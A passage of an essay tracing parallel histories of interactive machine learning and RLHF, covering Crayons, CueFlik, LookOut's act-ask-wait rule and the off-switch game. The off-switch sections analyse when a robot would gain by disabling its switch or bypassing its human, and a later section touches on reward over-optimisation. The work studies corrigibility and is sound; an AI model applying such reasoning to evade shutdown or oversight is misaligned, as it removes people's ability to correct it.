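# Interactive Machine Learning and Preference-Based Alignment: Two Parallel Histories

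## Two ways of teaching machines through people

Interactive machine learning and preference-based alignment are two fields of research on how people can teach software by judging and correcting what it does. Interactive machine learning developed mainly in human-computer interaction, from the late 1990s onward. Preference-based alignment took shape in reinforcement learning during the 2010s, and its methods are now part of how the leading chatbots are trained. Researchers in the two fields have asked many of the same questions, mostly separately.

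*A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) presented Crayons, a program for interface designers who knew nothing about machine learning. A designer painted over the hand in a photograph, and within about three seconds the program built a classifier, a rule for sorting pixels into skin and background. It laid the result over the picture, so the designer could see where the classifier was wrong and paint there next. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a different kind of teaching, done by contractors for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Unlike the designer, who was training a tool for their own use, a contractor had to guess what a stranger wanted. The contractor read a request, often one typed by a customer, and ranked four to nine answers to it. Engineers later trained a model on a dataset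 of these rankings, and the procedure didn't show the contractor what effect any one ranking had.

### The basic terms

Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the field that studies how people use computers and applies the findings to the design of systems. The University of Glasgow's *What's HCI?* repeats a 1992 definition from SIGCHI, the field's professional society, which covers the design and evaluation of interactive systems and "the study of the major phenomena surrounding them". ACM's curriculum page, *HCI*, lists psychology, ergonomics, design and anthropology among the field's sources. So an HCI researcher who builds a program that learns will usually also watch people use it.

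Interactive machine learning differs from ordinary machine learning in how the model changes. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes its updates as rapid (the model responds to input immediately), focused (only one aspect of the model changes) and incremental (each change is small). A person can therefore try something, look at the effect and adjust the next input. As an example of the slower process, the paper gives a project to group protein structures. Machine learning specialists showed a grouping to biochemists, who objected that a cluster was too small or that two proteins did not belong together. The specialists then retuned the algorithm before the next meeting. The team later wrote algorithms that let people inspect many groupings in one sitting.

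In end-user teaching, the person who trains a model is also the person who will use it, and needs no expertise in machine learning. In *Interactive Machine Learning*, a set of slides for an MIT course, Knox adds the condition that people must give their input on purpose, as teachers. By that definition, a film service learns interactively from a viewer's ratings but not from their viewing history. OpenAI's contractors taught on purpose but lacked the tight loop.

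Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent, a program that chooses actions, to collect as much numerical reward as it can through trial and error. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains it with a thermostat that reads the room temperature, switches the heater on or off, and earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. At first it switches the heater at random. Over many rounds, the choices that earn points become more frequent, until the thermostat heats the room only when it is cold.

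In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace the word "reward" to the psychology of animal conditioning. They point out that engineers expect a reward to be stable, so that the same action in the same situation always earns the same amount, whereas people's preferences drift. A reward can also be hard to write down. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. A simple formula over the robot's sensor readings will often reward behaviour that isn't what the person wanted.

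A person can supply the missing signal instead. In evaluative feedback, the person gives a reward, a punishment or a rating to show the agent how good or bad a behaviour was. In a preference comparison, the person only picks the one they prefer from two or more outputs or behaviours.

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with what people intend or value. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) frames it as the problem of creating agents that behave as their user intends. *Scaling Up AI Alignment* (Singh, 2026) defines alignment much more broadly, as the design of AI that contributes to human goals and values, for individuals and for society. This definition would include much of ordinary HCI.

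In active learning, a branch of machine learning, the program picks the examples it is least sure about and asks a person, whom researchers call an oracle, for the answers. Much of the technical work makes the oracle assumption, which is that a human teacher will answer any question at no cost and with at most random error. Amershi and colleagues objected to it under the heading "Users Are People, Not Oracles", citing a 2010 study in which a robot's stream of questions annoyed the people teaching it. Christiano and colleagues made some allowance for error by designing their algorithm to treat one answer in ten as random and the rest as following, with some noise, a hidden reward in the person's mind.

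### RLHF in three steps

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model to predict human judgements, usually comparisons, and then uses the model's scores to train an agent or language model. This saves labour because an RL agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and having a person score all of it would be too expensive. Instead, people judge a small sample and the reward model scores the rest.

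A chatbot starts as a language model that can only continue text. Lambert illustrates this by prompting one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and related training, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped.

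Training begins with demonstrations. Labellers are people, usually paid, who produce training data by judging model outputs. At this stage they write good answers themselves, and the model learns to imitate them. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this stage of training InstructGPT, the family of models from the 2022 project.

The labellers then rank several answers to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, so nine ranked answers yield 36 comparisons. The reward model learns from these pairs to score any answer, giving higher scores to the kind of answer that people preferred. It is a language model modified to output a score instead of words.

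Reinforcement learning is the last stage and needs no new human judgements. The language model receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 unlabelled prompts. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, training the language model too hard on its scores can produce text that scores well but that nobody would choose. The engineers therefore subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model drifts from the version trained on demonstrations.

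Developers can repeat the process by collecting comparisons of the improved model's answers and fitting a new reward model to them, though most of the comparisons for InstructGPT came from models fine-tuned only on demonstrations. The learning problem is smaller than the thermostat's because each episode is a single prompt and answer, and the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next.

The person is still part of a loop, but it is long and loose. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the looseness as an advantage. The methods they survey let the agent carry on without waiting for the person, who need not always be present. They consider this key to making the approach practical. An HCI researcher would ask what the person loses by not seeing the result. Both reactions are reasonable, and I think the evidence in particular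 cases has to decide between them.

### Two lines of work and the people between them

Interactive machine learning predates its use in HCI. In about 1998, *Building Pixel Classifiers using the Interactive Teacher/Learner (ITL) System*, by Piater and Mincheva, described a program that learned to label the pixels of an image from a person's mouse clicks. In 2000 Ware, Frank and colleagues titled a University of Waikato report *Interactive machine learning*. Crayons and a companion paper, *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003), brought the term into HCI, and user studies followed. In 2007 Stumpf and colleagues asked people to correct an email classifier in whatever way came naturally. By 2011 Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman had built the Wekinator, which musicians used to train instruments to respond to gestures. The 2014 article by Amershi and colleagues brought this work together.

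Over the same years, a few RL researchers let people give the rewards. Kaufmann and colleagues list a 2001 paper by Isbell and colleagues among the early examples, along with TAMER, a method Knox and Stone introduced in 2009. In 2011, two groups independently proposed preference-based RL, which replaces numerical rewards with judgements such as "this behaviour is better than that one". Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, scaled this approach to deep neural networks in 2017, with contractors comparing video clips one or two seconds long. A year later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposed learned rewards as a general route to alignment.

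Researchers next applied RLHF to language models, starting with a first experiment in 2019, followed by summaries in 2020 and InstructGPT and ChatGPT in 2022. Lambert describes RLHF as now one part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes RL on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics.

The two fields overlap. Human-robot interaction, which studies how people and robots work together, belongs to both histories. In a 2008 study, Thomaz and Breazeal had people use rewards to teach a simulated agent to bake a cake, and Amershi and three colleagues discuss that study in the same article as Crayons. The four came from HCI, robotics and RL. One of them, Knox, wrote a dissertation on learning from human reward, joined Breazeal's group at the MIT Media Lab, and taught a course there with Crayons among its opening examples. The 2017 paper on human preferences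 cites Knox's TAMER.

The two traditions also overlapped in preference-based RL. Its researchers shared HCI's interest in teachers who are not experts, but they mostly worked on small problems with hand-made descriptions of the agent's situation. Crowdsourcing research, which studies how to get dependable work from many people recruited online, is also relevant to RLHF, since OpenAI found its roughly 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI.

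Researchers also differ on where RLHF belongs. Kaufmann and colleagues place it at the intersection of artificial intelligence and HCI. Lambert traces its origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system towards a goal. These accounts are compatible, since a method can be related to a field without originating in it, but a student would read quite different work depending on which account they followed.

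### How to tell whether a finding was inherited

Four questions help settle whether an early finding reached the later work. What did the early work show, and when? Did later researchers reach the same result? Did they cite the early work? Was their setting similar enough for the finding to apply?

The answers place each finding in one of four categories. A finding is *inherited* if later researchers adopted it and credited the earlier work, and *found again* if they reached it without crediting that work. It is *neglected* if it was relevant but they did not use it. It *did not carry over* if the later systems differ in a way that makes it inapplicable.

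Crayons had to retrain within three seconds to hold a designer's attention. Nobody retrains a large language model that quickly, so the finding did not carry over in that specific form. The broader claim that people teach faster when they can see the learner's current mistakes might well apply to labellers. If it does, researchers working on preference-based alignment may have neglected it.

The context of a citation matters too, because a writer may cite a work to acknowledge a debt or merely to fill out a list. Christiano and colleagues write that their way of asking for feedback "closely follows" a 2012 paper by Wilson and colleagues, and explain where they depart from it. In the same section they mention Secretan and colleagues (2008) and Brochu and colleagues (2010) only in a list of works that use human preferences outside RL. The debt to Wilson and colleagues is clear, but the other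 two citations show little more than that Christiano and colleagues knew of the work.

Searching by name would also miss a good part of the history. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the term RLHF appeared only in the 2020s, and the 2017 paper now cited as its foundation used the term "preference-based RL".

Resemblance is the weakest evidence that one system influenced another, partly because two systems that both have people pick the better option may have drawn separately on the same earlier work. The 2017 algorithm uses a 1952 statistical model of paired choices, and Singh traces the preference for comparisons over ratings to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927.

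In Piater and Mincheva's pixel program, the user clicked on mislabelled pixels and gave the right label. The program then updated its decision tree, a classifier made of successive tests, and relabelled the image, starting near the click. Training usually took a few minutes and fewer than ten clicks per class. On a larger terrain task, the trees kept more than 97% of the accuracy of a conventionally trained one and were many times smaller. Five years later, Crayons offered nearly the same cycle, also with decision trees. The 33 references in the Crayons paper include neither this program nor the Waikato report. Fails and Olsen named the Visual Apprentice as the system closest to theirs and said that Crayons differed from it in giving interactive feedback, which Piater and Mincheva's program had already done. The settings are close enough that the verdict is *found again*.

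Neither that verdict nor the missing reference shows whether Fails and Olsen had heard of the earlier program. They say they needed an algorithm that trained in seconds and discarded most of some 175 features per pixel, and they rejected neural networks and several other methods on those grounds. Piater and Mincheva wanted to reduce the expense of labelling training images by hand, and they worked with six features. Starting from such different problems, the two groups could easily have arrived at decision trees without any contact.

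## When software should act, ask or wait: LookOut and the off-switch game

Crayons, like Piater and Mincheva's pixel program, did nothing until somebody painted or clicked. By the mid-1990s other researchers were building programs that acted without being asked, for instance by suggesting web pages. HCI researchers disagreed about whether people would want this. A 1999 response to that debate included a mathematical rule for when a program should act on a person's behalf, ask first or do nothing. In 2016 a group at the University of California, Berkeley derived a closely related rule while studying whether a robot would let people switch it off.

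### Shneiderman against Maes

*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from two public debates between its authors that year. Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, defended direct manipulation, a term he coined in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the effect within a tenth of a second and can undo it. His FilmFinder showed 1,500 films as coloured dots, which the user filtered with sliders for length, year and type. He had also plotted the records of 4,700 young offenders, and some odd lines in the plot looked like a bug. Clicking on them showed a group of young people from one county, all brought in on the same day for possessing narcotics. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate such patterns, which people see at once.

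Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, argued for software agents, by which she meant programs that build up a record of a user's habits and interests, keep running while the user does something else, and take the initiative. Letizia, which Henry Lieberman built in her laboratory, looked ahead from the web page a person was reading and pointed out links that matched their interests. With Kasbah, a student could tell an agent to sell a used CD for $12, to go no lower than $9, and to hold out for two months. Maes argued that the web was too large and changeable to lay out on a screen, that most new users had no training, and that people with too much to do have to delegate. She said she would still want a mechanic to repair her car's engine, no matter how good the interface for doing it herself.

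Shneiderman's deeper worry was that talk of intelligent agents let both designers and users avoid responsibility. He thought people would take responsibility for decisions they had made themselves with tools they understood. Maes had given the autofocus camera as an everyday example of an agent. A colleague then photographed one of the debates with Shneiderman's own autofocus camera, not knowing that it focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, and almost all the pictures were useless.

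Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the billing suggested. Maes said that an agent still needed a good direct-manipulation interface, and that users had to be able to understand the agent and take back control. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", welcoming adaptive algorithms below the surface, like the ones that adjust a car engine, provided the controls stayed predictable. When someone in the audience asked about cockpits and medical systems, Maes replied that she had chosen problems where a mistake does little harm, because she doubted that agents would always be right. Shneiderman said that operators who can't predict an automatic system tend to disengage it in an emergency, even when it might have helped. Both answers depend on how likely the software is to be wrong and how much harm the mistake would do, but neither speaker offered a way to weigh one against the other.

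Predictability may also have been too strict a standard. In *User Interface Goals, AI Opportunities*, Lieberman (2009) pointed out that people use Microsoft Word even though they can't predict exactly where it will put a picture they insert. He thought reasonable behaviour was a better test for complex software.

### LookOut's decision rule

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research thought the two camps were drifting apart when they could be combining their work. His 1999 paper, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, set out twelve principles for mixed-initiative systems, in which either the person or the machine may take the next step. Several say that the software should estimate its uncertainty about the user's goal, ask when the answer matters enough to justify the interruption, and do less, but correctly, when that uncertainty is high. Others cover manners and recovery, such as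 making an unwanted service easy to dismiss.

Horvitz's test system, LookOut, ran on top of Microsoft's Outlook email and calendar program. Whenever the user opened a message, a classifier trained on about 1,000 emails estimated how likely the user was to want to schedule something. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct. If it could not work out a day and time, it showed the most relevant week. In one mode, an animated character asked its question aloud and accepted "nah" or "go away" as an answer. Shneiderman had attacked such characters two years earlier, but Horvitz wanted this one to behave like a courteous butler and leave when the user was busy.

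The choice between acting and waiting depends on four utilities, numbers for how good each outcome is for the user. The software may act or wait, and the user may or may not have the goal. If *p* is the probability that the user has the goal, the expected utility of acting is

*p* × u(act, goal) + (1 − *p*) × u(act, no goal)

and the expected utility of waiting is

*p* × u(wait, goal) + (1 − *p*) × u(wait, no goal).

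Each expression is a straight line when plotted against *p*. The lines cross at *p*\* = L / (L + B), where B is the benefit of acting over waiting when the user has the goal, and L is the loss from acting when the user does not. The software should act when *p* is above *p*\* and wait when it is below.

Asking adds a third line, with its own utilities for the two cases. An unwanted question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but when the user does want the action, asking first is a small nuisance that acting immediately would avoid. Horvitz put utilities on a scale from zero to one, but the illustrative figures below run from 0 to 100.

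| Choice | User has the goal | User does not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 100 | 0 | 100*p* |
| Wait | 40 | 100 | 100 − 60*p* |
| Ask | 85 | 75 | 75 + 10*p* |

B is 60 and L is 100, so software that can't ask should act once *p* passes 0.625. Waiting is worth 100 − 60*p*, asking is worth 75 + 10*p*, and acting is worth 100*p*. Software that can ask should therefore wait when *p* is below about 0.36, act when it is above about 0.83, and ask in between. At 0.625, acting and waiting are each worth 62.5, while asking is worth 81.25.

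The thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz noted that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in other work, which raises the threshold for acting, and that failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. If the user is concentrating and any question is 15 points worse than usual, asking is best only between about 0.57 and 0.67. If a question is more than 18.75 points worse than usual, asking is never the best choice, and the software should wait below 0.625 and act above it.

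LookOut also had to time its offers of help. Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on a message before they opened the calendar by hand. This delay grew with the length of the message, then levelled off. LookOut used a curve fitted to such data to decide how long to wait before making an offer, and it could also learn a particular user's timing.

The rule's weak point is the source of its utilities. LookOut came with default values and let users change them or set the two thresholds directly, but few people could say what an interruption is worth to them on a scale from zero to one. The rule is mathematically sound, but the 1999 paper does not show that following it helped users. Horvitz reported the timing data but did not compare people scheduling meetings with and without LookOut. Shneiderman had ended the debate by pleading for studies of real users doing real tasks.

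### Assistance as a game

The Berkeley work began from the difficulty of telling a machine what people want. Inverse reinforcement learning, an established technique, infers the reward a person is pursuing from their behavior. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identified two problems with using it for alignment. First, a robot that watches a person fetch coffee every morning could learn to pursue coffee for itself, when it should learn to bring the person coffee. Second, the technique assumes that the person is simply doing the task as well as possible, but someone who knows a robot is watching may slow down, explain, or show it where the spare coffee is kept.

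Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats the interaction between a human and a robot as a game in which both receive the same payoff, the human's reward. The human knows what that reward depends on, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over the possibilities. At each step both observe the state of the world, choose actions and see what the other did. Teaching by the human and learning by the robot both raise the shared payoff, so neither has to be programmed in.

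Their example involves paperclips and staples. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. If only the demonstration counted, the human would do best to make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that infers a general preference for staples will then make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 in the demonstration and gains 4.1 afterwards, so the best demonstration can differ from the choice that is worth most on its own.

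Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. The robot estimated the reward better when a simulated teacher chose its path to be informative than when the teacher took the most rewarding path. No people took part, so the experiment does not show how well people would choose such demonstrations.

### Why a robot might leave its off switch alone

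The same group applied the framework to the older worry that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016, usually cited by its 2017 publication date) reduced the problem to one decision. A robot has an available action whose value to the human, U, is known only to the human. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

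A rational human allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if it is negative. Suppose the robot assigns an 80% chance to the action being worth 10 and a 20% chance to its being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 8 − 4 = 4. If the robot defers, the human allows the action in the good case and stops it in the bad one, for an expected value of 8. The robot gains 4 by deferring. In general, the gain is the smaller of the expected harm that the human prevents and the expected benefit that the human allows. It can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

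Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, because the decision-maker can always ignore it. The robot can learn from the human's choice whether U is positive, but only if it treats that choice as evidence. A robot that models being switched off as a random event learns nothing from it, so it gains nothing by waiting.

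The gain from deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure of the good outcome instead of 80%, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring 9.9. The gain also depends on the human's judgement. At 80% confidence, deferring is better until the human gets about one decision in three wrong, but at 99% an error rate of about 2% removes the advantage. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

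The paper itself uses a gentler model of error, in which people are more likely to slip when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how quickly the human becomes more willing to allow the action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to defer when it is less sure of the action's value and when the human is better at telling good actions from bad ones.

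A designer can't just make the robot as unsure as possible, because it then becomes poor at choosing which action to propose. In the paper's simulations, this problem got worse as the number of available actions grew. The model also assumes that the human's decision is the only source of information about U. If there were another source, the robot might do better by disabling the switch, gathering the information and then deciding for itself.

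### The two rules side by side

The two derivations come to nearly the same calculation. With the value of waiting set to zero in the LookOut figures, acting gains 60 if the user has the goal and loses 100 if not, so these are the possible values of U. If a question were always answered accurately and put no burden on the user, asking would gain 60 in the first case and lose nothing in the second, so it would be best at every probability short of certainty, which is the off-switch result. In the LookOut table, though, asking gains only 45 in the first case and loses 25 in the second, because the question reduces the value to the user by 15 points or 25. As a result, at some probabilities LookOut should wait or act without asking.

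The off-switch game assumes that asking people for feedback places no burden on them. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 2022 analysis by Freedman and Gleave found this assumption necessary for the original game's main results. Because the game has a single decision, it does not model when to interrupt, whereas Horvitz measured how long people read before they were ready for an offer of help.

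Horvitz had no reason to ask whether LookOut might resist correction, because when it acted, it opened a calendar window that the user could edit or close. In the off-switch game, if the machine acts at once, the human loses the chance to object. Horvitz's rule measures every outcome by its value to the user, using numbers that the designer supplies. The Berkeley group asked what would lead a machine to keep accepting correction that it could prevent, a new question with no early version in the 1999 paper. They found that the answer depends on what the machine believes about the person.

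Garber and colleagues show how much the result depends on the human having at least as much information as the machine. In one of their examples, a user wants to delete some files and knows which version of the operating system is running. The assistant lacks that information but can detect whether the code it has obtained suits the old version or the new one. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly, with a payoff of -1, while new code on the old system crashes the computer, with a payoff of -5. Matching code has a payoff of 3 on the old version and 5 on the new. All four combinations are equally likely.

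If the assistant always asks, and the user has to answer without knowing which code it has, their best average payoff is 1. If it runs old code without asking and checks only before running new code, the average rises to 1.75. So even an assistant that perfectly shares the interests of a perfectly rational user should sometimes bypass them. Giving the user more information can make bypassing them optimal more often. But if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, the user can safely make every decision. Maes had asked for something similar in 1997 when she said that users must be able to understand what an agent does.

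### What reached the later work

Neither of the 2016 papers cites Horvitz, but both cite *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), which discusses a 1998 system by Horvitz and others that estimated whether a spreadsheet user needed help. Fern and colleagues modelled an assistant that sees what a person does but not the goal, and acts only when doing so should lower the person's expected costs. In a cooking game, 12 graduate students using the better version of the assistant carried out about 37% of the actions themselves. In a test on records of 810 requests to open or save a file, a simulated user needed an average of 1.23 clicks to reach the right folder with the assistant, compared with 1.37 with an existing predictor. The Berkeley group said its model differed by treating the person as a player who can choose to teach, whereas Fern and colleagues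 had treated the person as part of the environment.

That link is weak, and it does not include Horvitz's thresholds. "The Off-Switch Game" rediscovered the rule that a machine unsure of someone's wishes should compare acting, asking and holding back by their expected value to that person. The resemblance is not surprising, since both groups were using standard decision theory.

The original off-switch game neglected Horvitz's work on interruption and attention, although that work bore directly on the game's assumption that giving feedback doesn't burden people. Later work on the game has started to address this problem in its own terms. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models when an agent should call on human oversight if people can supply only a limited amount. This is closer to LookOut's problem than the 2016 model was, but a limit on people's capacity is still a cruder idea than accounting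 for whether a user is halfway through reading an email.

HCI researchers have continued to draw on the 1999 paper. In slides for a 2026 course on interaction design, Mutlu calls it "the foundational framework for proactive intelligent systems". Long and Chilton (2026) cite it in *SPEAR*, where they ask when language-model agents should act, ask, defer or pause. They also cite Morae, a 2025 system by Peng and colleagues that pauses an agent so that the user can make a choice.

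Asking too often and acting too soon are both more serious problems when an agent can spend money or delete files. An agent that ignores the burden of interrupting the user will ask too many questions, like the robot in the 2010 study. If it considers only that burden, it may make a purchase because the user probably wants it. In Horvitz's terms, the designer should give an unwanted purchase a much lower utility than an unwanted calendar window. If that utility is −900 in the table above instead of 0, the agent should ask unless it is about 98% sure the user wants the purchase.

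## End users training classifiers, from Crayons to EvalGen

LookOut had to find out whether its user wanted an appointment, and the software in the off-switch game had to find out what its proposed action was worth to the human. In both cases the person already knew the answer. When HCI researchers watched people train classifiers, however, they found that some changed their minds about what they were teaching. People taught better when they could see what the software had learned, but they often kept going too long.

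### Paint, view, correct

A designer using Crayons first names the classes, such as "Skin" and "Background", and gives each a colour. The designer then scribbles a little of each colour on a photograph and asks for a classifier. Crayons shows the classifier's output as a translucent colour layer over the whole photograph. The scribbles are on a separate layer, and the designer can fade either layer to see what is underneath.

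Fails and Olsen illustrate the loop with a picture of a hand. After the designer's first few strokes, the classifier labels too much of the picture as background, so the designer marks the missed parts of the hand as skin. The next classifier finds most of the hand but also labels some of the background as skin. The designer marks those areas as background, and the third classifier gives a good result. The designer then moves to the next photograph and corrects the classifier's errors there.

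Crayons gave up some accuracy for speed. Each test in a decision tree compares a feature with a threshold, and finding the best threshold for every feature takes too long for an interactive tool, so Crayons searched only the middle fifth of each feature's values. The resulting trees learned less well, but designers could correct them so quickly that they still reached a good classifier sooner. Fails and Olsen wanted the classifier to reflect the intent a designer had already expressed in examples, and cared less about how well it predicted that intent in new situations. A reward model has to predict well in new situations, because it scores thousands of answers that no labeller will see or correct.

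Five people with brief training tried Crayons on four problems: finding skin, paper cards on a table, a robot car on a carpet, and the spot from a laser pointer. They took an average of 39 seconds on the laser spot and 5 minutes 20 seconds on skin, and nobody needed more than seven minutes for any problem. Fails and Olsen compare this with the days, weeks or months that hand-programming could take, but they did not time anyone programming by hand, and they acknowledge that five users are too few for statistical significance.

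Their observations of how people worked are more useful. People who painted a little, looked at the result and painted again finished sooner than people who painted a lot before each retraining. Those who tried to out-guess the program were also slower. Four of the five participants said they had mainly watched which examples the classifier got right and which it got wrong.

The test was easy in one respect, because users never had to decide what counted as skin or when the classifier was good enough. Fails and Olsen had already labelled every pixel by hand, and users trained each classifier until it agreed with those labels on 98% of the pixels.

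### What to show, and when to stop

*CueFlik* (Fogarty, Tan and colleagues, 2008) described an image search program that left both decisions to the user. Someone who searches for "stereo" but wants only product photos can give CueFlik a few examples to match and a few to reject. The program then re-ranks up to 1,000 search results and saves the rule for later searches. A search for "scenic" shows why such rules are needed, since it returned several photos of a car, the Renault Scénic.

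To score an image, CueFlik measures its distance *d*₊ from the nearest accepted example and its distance *d*₋ from the nearest rejected one:

score = 1 − *d*₊ / (*d*₊ + *d*₋)

An image at distance 2 from an accepted example and 6 from a rejected one scores 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. The distance is a weighted sum of differences in colour, brightness, edges, shape and texture, and CueFlik learns the weights. If the accepted images are all mostly yellow and have nothing else in common, while the rejected ones are not yellow, hue gets most of the weight.

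Twelve volunteers tried six versions of the program. For each task, they received a printed sheet of ten target images and trained a rule to rank similar images highly. The researchers had removed the targets from the search results, so the volunteers couldn't see how well they were doing. Half the versions showed every result in ranked order, and the other half showed only the 50 best and 50 worst matches. The volunteers trained better rules with the versions that showed only the best and worst matches, and they used fewer examples and less time.

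Fogarty and colleagues suggest that the full ranking drew people's attention to the middle, where the program was least certain, and that people kept correcting small inconsistencies there. Because those images were hard to classify, the extra examples may have taught CueFlik irrelevant features. The study did not test this explanation, and the difference in quality was only just statistically significant (p ≈ 0.044). The explanation is consistent, though, with the finding that also offering the images active learning would choose had no significant effect on the quality of the rules. Images that are informative for the algorithm can still be a poor guide for a person judging how the training is going.

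The best and worst matches closely resemble images the user has already labelled, so Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2009), in *Overview-Based Example Selection in End-User Interactive Concept Learning*, had CueFlik show a more varied sample. It picked images unlike the ones already chosen but typical of those that remained. Twenty volunteers compared four versions of this overview with the earlier display. The table gives the average rank of the target images among roughly 1,000 results, where lower is better.

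| Measure | Best and worst matches | Varied overview |
|---|---|---|
| Target rank at the user's best point | 149 | 128 |
| Time to reach that point | 120 seconds | 108 seconds |
| Target rank at the end | 223 | 178 |
| Total time | 176 seconds | 197 seconds |

The overviews led to better rules, but the difference in how long people took to reach their best rule was not significant. With both kinds of display, people kept training after their rules had stopped improving. Overview users continued for 89 seconds after reaching their best rule, nearly half of the session, and in that time the targets fell by about 50 places. One participant said, "as I kept going it did worse".

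Part of this decline is probably an artefact, because the best value of a score that moves up and down at random will usually be better than its last, even without a downward trend. But the participants complained of the decline without having seen their scores during training, which suggests that at least some of it was real.

One remedy for overshooting is to let people go back. In *Examining Multiple Potential Models in End-User Interactive Concept Learning*, Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2010) tested two additions to CueFlik. The first, revision, let users undo a step, remove an example or return to an earlier model. The second was a visual history of recent models, with a graph of how reliable each one was likely to be.

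Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues reported in *Effective End-User Interaction with Machine Learning* (2011) that participants used revision in 68% of the tasks where it was available and finished with better models in the same amount of time. The 2010 paper reports the improvement for difficult concepts in particular. One participant compared training without revision to "typing on a keyboard without a backspace key".

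Participants who had the history spent more time and took more actions, but their models were no better overall. CueFlik estimated reliability for the graph with a standard method: it left out one labelled example at a time, trained on the rest, and checked whether the model classified the missing example correctly. Participants treated this estimate as a score to maximise. "I wanted the graph to go up", one said. Since the estimate depends entirely on images the user has chosen to label, adding easy examples can raise it without improving the ranking of other images. A similar problem arises in RLHF when a language model, rather than a person, over-optimises a reward model's scores, and engineers guard against it by penalising the language model for drifting too far from its starting point.

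Amershi and colleagues on the CueFlik team concluded that researchers had been wrong to ask users which class an object belonged to, as they had with earlier systems. The team wanted users to consider how different labels would affect the system, given their goals. The human in the Berkeley paperclip example reasons this way, choosing a demonstration for what the robot will infer from it. But a teacher can only do this if they can see, or at least predict, how the learner responds. InstructGPT's contractors could not see how their rankings changed the model, so an undo button would have helped them fix a misclick but not a ranking that had taught the model the wrong thing.

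### Students, a cellist and the Wekinator

Musicians train the Wekinator by giving it pairs of gestures and sounds, and a neural network computes sounds for the gestures in between. They then test the instrument by playing it, hearing what it has learned as they move.

In their 2014 article, Amershi and colleagues recount what Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman saw when students used the program in a course combining music and computer science. The students learned to recognise noise in their training examples and provide clearer ones. Some also changed their goals to suit what the network could do. A professional cellist training a gesture recogniser discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had believed.

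These observations had no comparison group, so they can't show how much the instruments improved. They do complicate the idea of an error in the training data. The cellist knew what she wanted, but her execution was flawed. The students who changed their goals are harder to interpret. A student who settles for a simpler instrument may have found a better idea or given up on a good one, and the training examples could look the same either way.

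### When the category moves

In 2008, a few CueFlik users had already changed their goals partway through training. They built a good rule based on how images looked, then decided to refine it by what the images meant. Their new examples looked different from the old ones, and the program re-ranked the results in ways they found unpredictable.

In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) named the general problem concept evolution, meaning that a person's idea of a category changes while they are labelling examples of it. Machine learning researchers use a similar term, concept drift, when the thing being labelled changes, as when spammers adopt new tricks. In concept evolution, the labeller's idea of spam can change even if the emails stay the same.

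The 2014 paper reports five experiments, including a controlled laboratory study. Amershi (2016) gave figures from this work in *Better Machine Learning Through Data*. Nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, an expert gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times and changed the label on about 37.

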